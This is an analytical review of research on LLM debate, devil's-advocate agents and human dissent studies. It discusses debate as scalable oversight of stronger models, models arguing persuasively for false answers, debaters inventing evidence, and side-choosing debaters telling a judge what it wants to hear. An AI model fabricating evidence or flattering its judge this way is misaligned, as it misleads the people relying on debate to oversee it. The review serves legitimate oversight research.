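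The two arguments in each pair supported opposite stances, so GPT-5-chat's own beliefs could have affected its ratings. If it shares the debaters' beliefs, though, that bias would have worked against the arguments it rated higher. A more serious problem is that the published debate prompts described a judge whose views Carro and colleagues had designed to conflict with the debater's. The debater was therefore writing for a hostile reader when it defended its belief and for a sympathetic one when it argued against it. The real judge never received this description and was told only to be objective, so some arguments may have lost because they were written for a different reader.

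### Debates with a right answer

Carro and colleagues tested the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute. A 2018 proposal relies on this assumption to let a person supervise a more capable AI system by judging a debate between two copies of it. Experiments in 2024 tested the proposal on questions with known answers, where one debater had to argue for something false.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters argued for different answers over three rounds. They could read the story and the judge could not, but a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in it. Language model judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had only the question and the answers. With a single consultant, who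 argued for the wrong answer half the time, the judges scored 54% and 78%.

Every model was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. Much of this advantage came from the text, because the correct side had better passages to quote. Model judges did best when they saw only quotations and worst when they saw only arguments, since a debater without quotations could invent a story. When human judges chose wrongly, the most common cause was a weak argument from the correct debater, who had usually chosen poor quotations.

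One result does suggest that models argue for false answers less persuasively than they could. Khan and colleagues had each consultant write several versions of an argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive. This helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues propose that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending incorrect ones, so the incorrect side had more room to improve. In debates, the same selection increased the correct side's advantage. A model assigned a stance may therefore be able to argue it more persuasively than it normally does, but a capable opponent can limit the damage when the stance is false.

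*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine sets of questions in reading, science, mathematics, logic and images. The debaters were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. The correct side again had an advantage with every debater tested, but it did not clearly grow with the debater's skill. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but its advantage over a judge answering alone was large only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge was the same model as the debaters and had the same information, debate lowered its accuracy on text questions.

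They also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic problems, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. In the other 12, which were about general questions, half the failures came from ambiguous wording and only two from obviously poor argument by the correct debater.

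Both experiments assume that the debater disbelieves the false side, which is only roughly true because models can be wrong. Both also use models whose training rewards honesty, and Kenton and colleagues warn that this may hamper a debater arguing for a wrong answer.

Some later work trains debaters to win. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rahman and colleagues on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, which recruited human judges with known mainstream or sceptical beliefs. The experiment on moral questions did not record the judge's beliefs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) again has a single model argue for its answer, but the user accepts the answer only if it passes a series of checks. Each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim, so the protocol relies less on the user's resistance to persuasive writing.

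### When the debater chooses its side

If assigned advocates argue badly, designers could let each debater pick the side it prefers. Kenton and colleagues studied this by reusing the debates with assigned sides. They used the label "protagonist" for the debater whose side matched the model's direct answer to the question. The other debater, a copy of the same model, had to argue against that answer.

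When the protagonist's answer was wrong, its opponent argued for the right answer, against the model's own belief. Judges identified the right answer much more often in these debates than when they heard only a consultant arguing for the wrong one. When the protagonist's answer was right, the opponent made judges slightly less accurate. An opponent that only confused judges would have moved their accuracy towards 50% in both cases. The gain on wrong answers was larger than the loss on right ones, which suggests that the opponent's arguments gave judges real information. An agent can apparently argue usefully for a correct answer that it would reject if asked directly.

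As in the benchmark tests, an opponent raises overall accuracy only if the model is wrong often enough. The debaters' model was right on 88% of questions with a source text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. To raise overall accuracy, the gain on wrong answers would therefore have to be more than 7.3, 5.3 and 2.4 times the loss on right ones. On questions with a source text, the judges were more accurate overall with the consultant than with debate. On text questions without a source text, debate roughly matched consultancy with the strongest judge and did worse with weaker judges.

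Judges did worse when the protagonist was wrong than when it was right. This could mean the opponent argued less well for an answer it disbelieved. But questions the model gets wrong are also harder than average, and the judge may well make the same mistake.

Letting a debater choose its side can make it less sincere. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, models that chose a side after reading about a judge with opposing views tended to take the judge's presumed side. Without that description, the same models rarely departed from their prior beliefs. Telling an agent to choose a side and win gives it a reason to say what the judge wants to hear instead of dissenting authentically.

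These choices also complicate Carro and colleagues' finding about speaking order. In their sequential debates, the second speaker won more than half the time in every pairing of models. With 290 debates per pairing and no bias, the second speaker should win about 145, and more than 161 only about one time in 40. The second speaker won far more than 145 in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. Carro and colleagues attribute this to the judge favouring the debater with the last word.

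However, the first speaker always chose its side and the second speaker got the other. Since first speakers tended to abandon their own belief to please the imagined judge, second speakers often got the stance that the models, and probably the real judge, believed. Reversing the speaking order did not fix this, because the new first speaker also chose its side and could make the same choice. Some of the apparent advantage of speaking second may therefore come from having the more popular stance, and assigning sides at random would show how much.

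Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates. Speaking second could still give a debater an advantage. If the correct debater speaks second half the time, that advantage raises accuracy in those debates and lowers it in the rest, so average accuracy can stay about the same.

### Confidence on both sides

Debaters do not seem to become less confident of winning as the other side makes its case. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. After each of three speeches, each debater privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Prasad and Nguyen repeated the experiment with copies of one model on both sides. The average ratings were as follows:

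| Debaters | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Copies that see each other's estimates | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so accurate estimates of the two sides' chances of winning must average 50%, even if one side has a much stronger case. By the end, both sides put their chances above 75% in 61.7% of the debates between different models. A prompt that told debaters to also consider how their opponent could win reduced the rise in confidence to about 3 percentage points. Human college debaters are also overconfident. They put their chances at 65% on average in one study, but their estimates vary much more.

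When Prasad and Nguyen had copies of the same model debate each other, the copies' closing estimates of their chance of winning averaged 75.2%. The two copies argued opposite sides, so at most one was defending what the model already believed. Even if every copy that argued for its belief had put its chance at 100%, the other copies would have averaged about 50%. Prasad and Nguyen did not measure what the models believed about the motions, but these estimates show that a model can be confident without believing its side. A debater's stated confidence is therefore a poor way for a judge to tell authentic dissent from an assigned stance.

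The opposition won about 70% of the debates between different models. Speaking second can't explain this, because both sides wrote their speeches for each round at the same time. The negative side also won more often in the translation and puzzle debates of Liang and colleagues, so judges may find it easier to side with the critic. However, the evidence is weak because the models that judged the policy debates often disagreed with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts on the same debate.

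### How this fits with easy concession

Carro and colleagues' debaters were very confident of winning, while agents in other experiments gave up their positions easily. The instructions explain much of the difference. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to win and not to concede, whereas the other agents had room to change their position.

Agents that must produce a common answer have a reason to converge, while debaters can disagree until the end because a judge makes the decision.

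The experiments also measure different things. In the test of political advocates, Dietrich classified which side each text took, while Carro and colleagues counted verdicts and Prasad and Nguyen recorded how strongly debaters expected to win. A debater could admit halfway through that its opponent has the better case, lose the verdict and still expect to win. In Carro and colleagues' ratings, that loss would look like weak persuasion rather than a failure to keep arguing its side.

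Carro and colleagues' prompt prohibited conceding, but they report no check on whether the debaters obeyed, so some may have conceded anyway. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend an incorrect answer, and reduced the problem by revising the prompts and choosing more plausible wrong answers. Radharapu and colleagues used another copy of the model as a critic to keep the written cases for each stance from conceding to the other side. Researchers could measure how much of the penalty for arguing against a belief comes from concession by classifying the moral debates in the same way as Dietrich's texts, then recalculating the ratings without the debates in which a debater conceded.

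## Experiments that change the opponent's training, model or information

Most of the assigned opponents described so far differed from the agents they opposed only in their prompts. A prompt can make a model disagree, but it doesn't make the model better at finding mistakes and usually supplies no new facts about the case. Researchers have tried to address these limits by training the critic, using another company's model, controlling which agents read one another, or giving agents different documents. In all but one older study of trained debaters, the agents were free to agree, so these experiments provide mostly indirect evidence of how such changes would help a strict devil's advocate.

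### Rewarding a critic for corrections

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) used this method to train copies of a small model for two roles. Three generators answer a mathematics problem separately, then three critics read those answers and give their own. The critics' prompt includes the other answers "as additional advice" and an instruction to give an updated answer, but no instruction to object.

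A critic rewarded only for being right can do well by copying generators that are usually right. Pulici and colleagues therefore compare each critic with the generators on the same problem. The score that drives its training is

$$A = 2(c - g) + \ell,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, $g$ is the share of generators that were right, and $\ell$ is a smaller term that favours short answers. Leaving length aside, a right answer scores 2 when every generator was wrong and 0 when every generator was right. A wrong answer scores 0 in the first case and −2 in the second.

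The incentive to correct others is weaker than it looks. The generators answer first, so $g$ is already fixed when the critic answers, and a right answer always earns 2 points more than a wrong one. In the basic form of this training, subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on the critic's answer affects how noisy the learning is, but not its average direction. The standard method subtracts a different baseline, the average score of the critic's own sampled answers, and rescales the result. The two methods are therefore not equivalent, but it isn't obvious why the new one should favour correcting over copying.

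The trained system averaged 41.9% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 39.9% for untrained copies in the same roles, a difference too large to be chance. Critics trained with the standard score reached 41.1%. The new score's 0.8-point advantage over the standard one is within noise over ten runs (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 1.8).

Pulici and colleagues rely more on how often the critics corrected the generators' consensus. The rate was 19.6% for the trained system, 18.5% for untrained copies and 19.3% for the next best model. They define the rate as a share of all questions, not only of those the generators got wrong, and it doesn't count the right answers that the critics changed to wrong ones. The trained generators scored 36.7% on their own, and the critics raised that by only 5.2 points. If the critics corrected the consensus on 19.6% of questions, they must have changed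 it from right to wrong on roughly 14%. DeepScaleR, a model trained on much more data, had the lowest correction rate, 16.9%, yet gained almost as much from its critics and finished at 44.3%.

Training probably made the critics more useful, since untrained critics added only 3.8 points to their generators' accuracy. But Pulici and colleagues give no correction rate for critics trained with the standard score, so their results don't show whether the new score produced better correctors. They also did not compare the system, which generates about 34,000 tokens per question, with a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

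### Debaters trained against copies of themselves

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to argue assigned sides. They used Khan and colleagues' setup, in which the judge cannot read the story under debate. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in its side, with no extra reward for defending the right answer.

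In experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, the fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had learned only by imitation. The judge, a specially trained GPT-4 Turbo, became 4 percentage points more accurate. Its accuracy did not improve when they trained a lone consultant to persuade it.

Training made the debaters' cases stronger, but it may not have made them better at answering each other. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. To find out how much rebuttal mattered, Arnesen and colleagues compared four arrangements, averaging the judge's accuracy over all stages of training:

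| What the judge reads | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for either answer | 68 |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the scores combined | 72 |
| Two consultants side by side, neither having read the other | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

Judges were nine points more accurate with a debate than with a lone consultant. Seven of those points came from hearing a case for both answers. At most two came from letting the debaters reply, and judges were just as accurate in debates without replies. The opponent helped mainly by quoting passages that the other side had no reason to quote. This benefit depends on the judge not having the story, so the result may not carry over to a group in which everyone has read the same material.

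### A different company's model in each role

Using a different model is another way to make an opponent less like the group. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gives models from three vendors different roles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini is a "Rigorous Auditor" that must not change its answer unless it finds a logical error in its own reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is a "Balanced Analyst" that is open to stronger arguments. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 is an "Intuitive Challenger" that looks for unconventional solutions but, according to its prompt, can be swayed by confident-sounding arguments. The agents answer alone, debate for two rounds and then vote.

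On 686 of 1,754 questions the final vote was two to one, and the lone agent was right in 175 of these cases, or 25.5%, so always following the dissenter would usually give the wrong answer. He and colleagues trained a classifier made of decision trees to recognise when the minority was right. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its answer throughout, whether it introduced new arguments and how often other agents endorsed its reasoning. Eight of the features are ratings by GPT-4o, but the classifier still worked without them, with a somewhat smaller gain.

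The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy from 74.3% to about 76%. Some of this gain is probably luck, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of the six test sets using the same predictions they then scored. The best single threshold for all six, chosen the same way, raised accuracy by 1.1 points instead of 1.7.

GPT-4o did worse when it read the whole debate and picked the answer itself, with 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones. He et al. conclude that a model judge shares the debaters' blind spots. That is plausible, but their scoring exaggerates the harm if both sides were ever wrong. They count 511 wrong reversals for a policy of always following the minority. This equals the number of splits in which the minority was wrong, so the count apparently includes any switch from one wrong answer to another. If at least 24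 of the judge's 94 wrong reversals were such switches, its reversals did not lower overall accuracy.

Each model kept one role throughout the experiment, so the results don't show whether the roles or the models produced useful dissent. For instance, GPT-4o-mini was the dissenter in six of the classifier's nine wrong reversals. Its prompt tells it to resist the group, which could have made it keep bad answers, or it could be a weaker model that argues plausibly. Rotating the three roles among the three models would separate these explanations.

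*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating them. It compares groups with and without personas, made up of either three copies of one model or three different models. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary debate averaged over four test sets, calculated from the paper's results. The small-model groups used either Qwen3 alone or a mixture of Qwen3, Llama and GLM. The large-model groups used either Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone or a mixture of Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and they faced harder questions.

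| Group | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, no personas | 70.2 | 44.6 |
| Copies with personas | 71.4 | 48.5 |
| Different models, no personas | 77.4 | 60.9 |
| Different models with personas | 79.0 | 63.0 |

Changing the models helped far more than adding personas, but the mixed groups may also have contained better models. On 30 hard competition problems, copies of Claude scored 53.3% and the mixed group scored 86.7%, which GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek might have matched alone. The personas were also working styles, such as a "Rigorous Formalist" and a "Creative Explorer", and none had to oppose anyone. The comparison suggests that the model mattered more than the role in He and colleagues' system too, but an instruction to attack the group's answer could help or hurt more than a working style does.

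### Learning whom to heed

The main aim of Wu, Song and colleagues was to stop agents from giving way to a wrong majority. Their method, DEAR, leaves the models and their roles alone and controls who reads whom:

1. After each round, a program measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are.

2. A small network uses these similarities to decide, for every pair of agents, whether one will see the other's answer in the next round.

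3. A second network sets how random each agent's next answer will be. Both networks learn from questions with known answers and earn a reward when the group ends up right.

In one debate, three copies of a model had to count the loops in a physics diagram from an expression containing $1/(4\pi)^6$. Each loop contributes $1/(4\pi)^2$, so there are three loops, but two of the agents answered six. DEAR hid their responses from the agent that was right, which rechecked its work and kept its answer. The other two could read that agent's response. One redid the calculation and switched to three, and the other switched a round later.

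The study measures harmful conformity, the share of cases in which an agent with the right answer switches to the majority's wrong answer, and beneficial correction, the share in which an agent with a wrong answer switches to the majority's right answer. The figures below are percentages averaged over four test sets with copies of Qwen3.

| Method | Harmful conformity | Beneficial correction | Accuracy |
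|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 39.7 | 73.2 | 82.2 |
| CortexDebate | 20.0 | 70.2 | 81.5 |
| DEAR | 15.8 | 87.0 | 88.3 |

CortexDebate, an earlier method that selects peers by the models' stated confidence, halved harmful conformity but did not improve accuracy. Its dissenters were more persistent, but agents with wrong answers were also slightly less willing to accept correction. DEAR made agents more useful as opponents, because they held out more often when they were right and gave way more often when they were wrong.

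How DEAR achieves this is less clear, because similarity scores do not directly show which agent is right. The network may be unable to distinguish a lone agent with the right answer from a lone agent with a wrong one. It also receives each agent's persona, so it may have learned to favor some personas over others. Changing the randomness could also contribute, since an agent that answers more randomly is more likely to abandon its first answer. Wu, Song and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when they removed peer selection, but they report the two conformity measures only for the complete system. Those measures may also rest on few cases, because a right agent seldom faces a wrong majority on test sets where accuracy is above 90%.

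### Documents that the other agents lack

None of these changes gives the opponent a fact that the other agents don't have. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat differed only in their assigned roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert. They read the same claim and evidence and decided separately whether the evidence supported the claim. Then they read each other's arguments and decided again.

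The second round added little. Its median argument had a semantic distance of 0.068 from everything said in the first round, where 0 means no new content. Ji then used a program to rewrite the role prompts. One new skeptic prompt gained 5 to 6 points in two comparisons, but the first result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tried. On 49 of 120 test items, the panel was wrong with every version of the prompts.

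The skeptic also had less power than its role implied. It could veto a claim on a split vote, but a rule that let any two matching votes decide was applied first. Three yes-or-no votes always include two that match, so the veto could matter only when at least one of the three agents failed to give a clear verdict.

Ji argues that discussion can draw attention to overlooked details but cannot add a missing source. The argument is sound, but the 49 errors don't demonstrate it, because the task was to judge the supplied evidence and every agent already had all the documents it needed. The errors show that copies of the same model misread the same text in the same way. Using a different model might fix that problem, but adding another document would not.

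For questions about the world, where the group's documents may be incomplete, private evidence has a clearer advantage. In the formal model of Chen and colleagues, a judge starts from what it already knows, $X_0$, and each debater's message $m_i$ shifts its estimate by

$$l_i = \log \frac{P(m_i \mid \text{answer right}, X_0)}{P(m_i \mid \text{answer wrong}, X_0)}.$$

When an advocate always objects, the objection alone gives a judge no reason to change its estimate. Suppose instead, in an invented example, that a judge thinks a bridge design is 80% likely to be safe, or odds of 4 to 1. The opponent then produces a failed load test, which a role prompt could not have supplied. That result is eight times as likely if the design is unsafe, so the odds fall to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance that the design is safe.

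*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested giving agents private evidence without assigning any of them to oppose the others. Its system, InfoDelphi, answers yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, using up to 30 documents per question. The three agents, all copies of GPT-5.4-mini, each receive the most relevant half of the documents, and the rest are divided among them. Each agent makes a forecast with reasons, reads the others', and forecasts again.

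On 375 questions, the system was right 77.9% of the time, 4 to 8 percentage points more often than the strongest single-agent and multi-agent alternatives. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.178. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Most of the gain disappeared when all the agents had the same documents or when they couldn't read each other's reasons. In one example, agents with identical documents assigned about 33% probability to the eventual outcome, while agents with private documents assigned about 94%.

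The alternatives drew on the same pool of documents, so InfoDelphi's advantage came from dividing the evidence rather than adding to it. Li, Tao and colleagues explain the gain with a model in which agents' errors become less correlated as the proportion of public evidence shrinks. If half the evidence is public, and public and private evidence cause equally large errors, the correlation is 0.5, compared with 1 when all the evidence is public. The model probably overstates the benefit for copies of the same language model, because it assumes that errors from different private documents are independent, and copies may misread different documents in similar ways.

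Some designs instead give critics less information. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an "evidence reader" may use the supporting text, while agents without access are prompted to rely on their role and the debate so far. A skeptic without access can notice when the evidence reader contradicts itself but can't check whether the text supports the reader's answer.

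None of these experiments gives documents or search tools only to an agent that must oppose the group. InfoDelphi could test this setup if one of its three agents were told to argue against the majority forecast. If that agent did better with private documents than with shared ones, and better than an agent with the same private documents but no instruction to oppose, then the private documents and the opposing role would each have helped.

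Such an opponent would also create two problems for the judge. It could invent a document that nobody else can see, much as Chen and colleagues' debaters fabricated evidence. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed procedure for checking agents' decisions, therefore gives agreement among models little weight unless it comes with new, audited evidence, and objections call for the same caution. The second problem arises even when every document is genuine. An opponent rewarded for finding fault, with a search engine and enough time, can find something damaging about almost any plan. The judge then has to consider how surprising the find is, given how hard the opponent looked. A failed load test found after a thousand searches for bad news is weaker evidence than one found in the first file.

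## Group experiments with human and AI devil's advocates

How seriously people take an objection can depend on why they think someone raised it. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied this by showing people the same objection with different explanations of why a group member had made it. People who believe a case may argue it better than people who are only playing a part, but using the same words removes that advantage, so any remaining difference must come from the listeners.

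### The same arguments from a believer and a role-player

Nemeth describes two such experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, which began in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges between "$1 to $75,000" and "over $525,000". Everyone started below $150,000.

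The researchers staged the discussion. Each participant read prewritten arguments that seemed to come from the other three. Two of the three always shared the participant's preference for a low award. The behaviour of the third, person B, depended on the condition:

- with no dissent, B also favoured a low award;
- with authentic dissent, B argued for a high award as B's own opinion;
- with a devil's advocate, B made exactly the same arguments for a high award, but because the experimenter had asked B to play that role.

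Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers noted whether each thought was the participant's own or paraphrased the discussion or case material, and whether the participant had considered one side or both. People who had faced an authentic dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to the two sides. Compared with them, people who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their own position. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, describe this as bolstering the initial viewpoint.

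Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate does the reverse of what it is meant to do, but the results she describes support only the narrower claim that it works less well than an authentic dissenter. She gives no figure on this measure for people who met no dissent, and they may also have thought mostly of reasons for a low award. In that case, the advocate had no effect rather than a harmful one. Her account also gives no sample sizes or averages, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

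In the second experiment, groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member was an accomplice who typed comments from the same script in every condition, but what the other members believed about her varied. They saw her as either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one who openly disagreed with the position she had to argue, or one who openly agreed with it. The participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could.

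Authentic dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three devil's advocates did. It made no detectable difference whether the advocate believed her position or whether the others knew what she believed, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one. The most revealing comparison is between the authentic dissenter and the advocate who believed her position. They held the same view, the group knew it, and they typed the same comments, but the experimenter had asked one of them to play devil's advocate.

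### Why a role might weaken an objection

Nemeth suggests several reasons. Playing a role takes no courage and shows no conviction. Listeners can't be sure whether a role-player believes what she says. They also have no hope of changing her mind, so they may not bother to argue back. In an interview with Ilaria Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth compares a real dissenter's challenge to a smack on the head that makes people rethink an issue.

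The second experiment counts against one of these reasons. Listeners who knew that the advocate believed her position had little to be uncertain about, yet she was no more effective than the other advocates. The experiment also shows that the dissenter doesn't have to be open to persuasion, since the authentic dissenter was following a script too and would not have changed her position. The participants' belief that they could change her mind may still have mattered.

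Some discounting of a devil's advocate is perfectly reasonable. In the invented example with 20 wrong plans in every 100, a convincing argument from an advocate who always objects raised the chance of error to 43%, or odds of 3 to 4. Suppose that the colleague who objects only when she sees a problem makes the same argument. If her decision to object, which is three times as likely for a wrong plan, is evidence in addition to her argument, the odds become

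$$\frac{3}{4} \times 3 = \frac{9}{4},$$

or 69%. This overstates the gap somewhat, because her argument is presumably part of why she objected.

By this reasoning, listeners should give an advocate known to believe her position about as much weight as they give the colleague. Nemeth's participants did not respond that way, though the number of solutions people propose only indirectly indicates how much weight they gave her. Perhaps the formal role made the discussion feel like an exercise. The experiment shows that assigning the role mattered, but not which of its effects on the listeners was responsible.

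Neither experiment shows that authentic dissent led to more accurate decisions, because compensation for pain has no correct amount and a longer list of solutions helps only if the group then chooses a good one.

### Better than silence, worse than a believer

Earlier research was more favourable to devil's advocacy. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk write that past studies found better group performance with devil's advocacy than with expert-based approaches that involved no conflict. Those studies found the same advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative plan. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of devil's advocacy as finding that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not.

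These results are compatible with Nemeth's. Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having none, while Nemeth was mainly interested in how the role compares with authentic dissent. An appointed critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. The results would conflict only if bolstering made people decide worse than they would have with no dissent, and Schwenk's summary suggests that it usually doesn't.

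Whether to appoint a devil's advocate therefore depends on whether anyone in the group already disagrees. If nobody does, appointing one may help, because there is no authentic dissent to lose. But giving the role to a member who already disagrees could make her dissent less effective, as it did in Nemeth's second experiment.

Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry. They gave 25 groups a complicated planning task with no clear structure. The members of each group had either all scored high or all scored low on cognitive complexity. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to produce them than groups using dialectical inquiry. The better assumptions suggest that a critic with no rival plan to promote may examine the proposed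 plan more closely. But there were only about six groups for each combination of method and complexity, and the comparison doesn't show whether either method was better than an ordinary discussion.

Two experiments varied both real disagreement and devil's advocacy. The first, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Before meeting, all three members favoured the same option in some groups, while one member disagreed with the other two in others. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate at preventing groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option, and the groups' confidence was an important part of the explanation. Presumably, members who already disagree are less sure of themselves and keep looking for evidence against their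 choice.

This study is closer to working life than Nemeth's experiments because the members made their own arguments. But that also means it can't separate the effect of the role from the quality of the arguments, since the real minority may have made a better case.

The second experiment concerned escalating commitment, the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or put even more into it. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives. They then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and told some groups to give one member the role of devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both disagreeing members and a devil's advocate. In that setting, the procedure apparently complemented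 authentic dissent rather than replacing it. Less escalation isn't always wiser, since an investment that has lost money can still be the better one from now on. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss how rational the groups' behaviour was.

Real disagreement can help a group even when none of its members is right. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues used a hidden profile task, in which each member has only part of the information and the group can identify the best option only by combining it. For example, three people might be choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same two strengths of the first candidate, and each also knows a different strength of the second. Each person therefore prefers the first candidate, although the group as a whole knows three strengths of the second.

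Groups hardly ever solved the task when all their members began with the same wrong choice. They solved it significantly more often when members disagreed, even if everyone was wrong at first, and more often still if one member had preferred the right option from the start. A lone dissenter helped as much as three members with three different preferences. Disagreement helped mainly by making the discussion more intense.

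Model copies that all read the same documents have no private information to pool. InfoDelphi's forecasting agents each have some private documents, so they come much closer to a hidden profile.

### An AI that writes or relays objections

Colleagues may dislike or isolate a human devil's advocate who constantly opposes them. Several researchers have given the role to an AI agent instead, which spares the group's members this risk.

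In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues had groups make risk predictions while an LLM agent challenged their conclusions. According to the summary in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, the groups examined the information more carefully, and their decisions could improve under the right conditions. The task had verifiable answers, so better decisions meant more accurate predictions. However, a group has to know whether those conditions hold before it can rely on the agent.

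Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, designed an AI devil's advocate that could also voice authentic dissent. A member who is afraid to contradict the group can privately send an objection to the system, which rewords it and posts it to the group as its own view. If the system receives no private message, it writes an objection itself. Lee and colleagues expected junior members to feel safer because nobody could trace an objection to them.

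The same research group then tested the system on 96 people in South Korea. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided them into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" chosen at random. The groups discussed whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The researchers told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the junior to make a bold choice, so the junior usually began as the only dissenter. The seniors also decided at the end whether the junior would get a bonus, although everyone actually received the same pay.

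Every group held one 20-minute discussion without AI and one with it. The agent wrote its own objections in all groups, and in half of them it also relayed the junior's private objections, though only the junior knew it was doing so. The agent ran on GPT-4o and spoke after every eight messages, usually by acknowledging the group's view and then asking a gentle question. The chat window labelled its messages as coming from an AI.

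The table shows the juniors' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7 and the average amount of text they typed.

| Juniors' responses | No AI | AI writes its own objections | AI also relays private ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

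Juniors who could use the relay felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied, the opposite of its intended effect. They typed more, but this is weak evidence that they participated more, because the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons and the number of messages did not change. Each version of the agent was tested with only 12 juniors, so the averages are uncertain.

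Interviews suggest this happened partly because seniors often disregarded the agent. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing when the agent had written the ignored objection itself, but when the objection was theirs, they watched the group ignore it without being able to claim it. Some juniors also found the agent's rewording too formal. Juniors had to decide what to tell the agent while following the discussion, then wait up to eight messages for it to speak.

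The relay resembles the believing advocate in Nemeth's second experiment because in both cases the group received a sincere objection as a devil's advocate's routine contribution. The causes may differ, since the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study did not know that a person was behind some of the messages and discounted them because they came from an AI. To separate the effect of the assigned role from that of the AI source, researchers could attribute the same objection to a person or an AI and present it as either an opinion or an assigned role.

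The agent that wrote its own objections had better results, at least for the juniors' mood. One junior said it helped not to be the only one who stood out. Nemeth similarly argues that a single challenge to a majority frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. The earlier experiment on conformity in language models found a comparable effect when a planted participant gave a second wrong answer.

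However, about 80% of the final decisions followed the seniors' preference, and Lee and colleagues say the agent's objections left decisions largely unchanged. This doesn't prove that the groups made mistakes, because the tasks had no right answer and three people out of four would often get their way anyway. (Nemeth told Schlitz that in real juries, the majority on the first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time.) But an agent that makes a junior more satisfied without changing what the group does could easily become ritual opposition, because everyone would feel that the group had heard another view.

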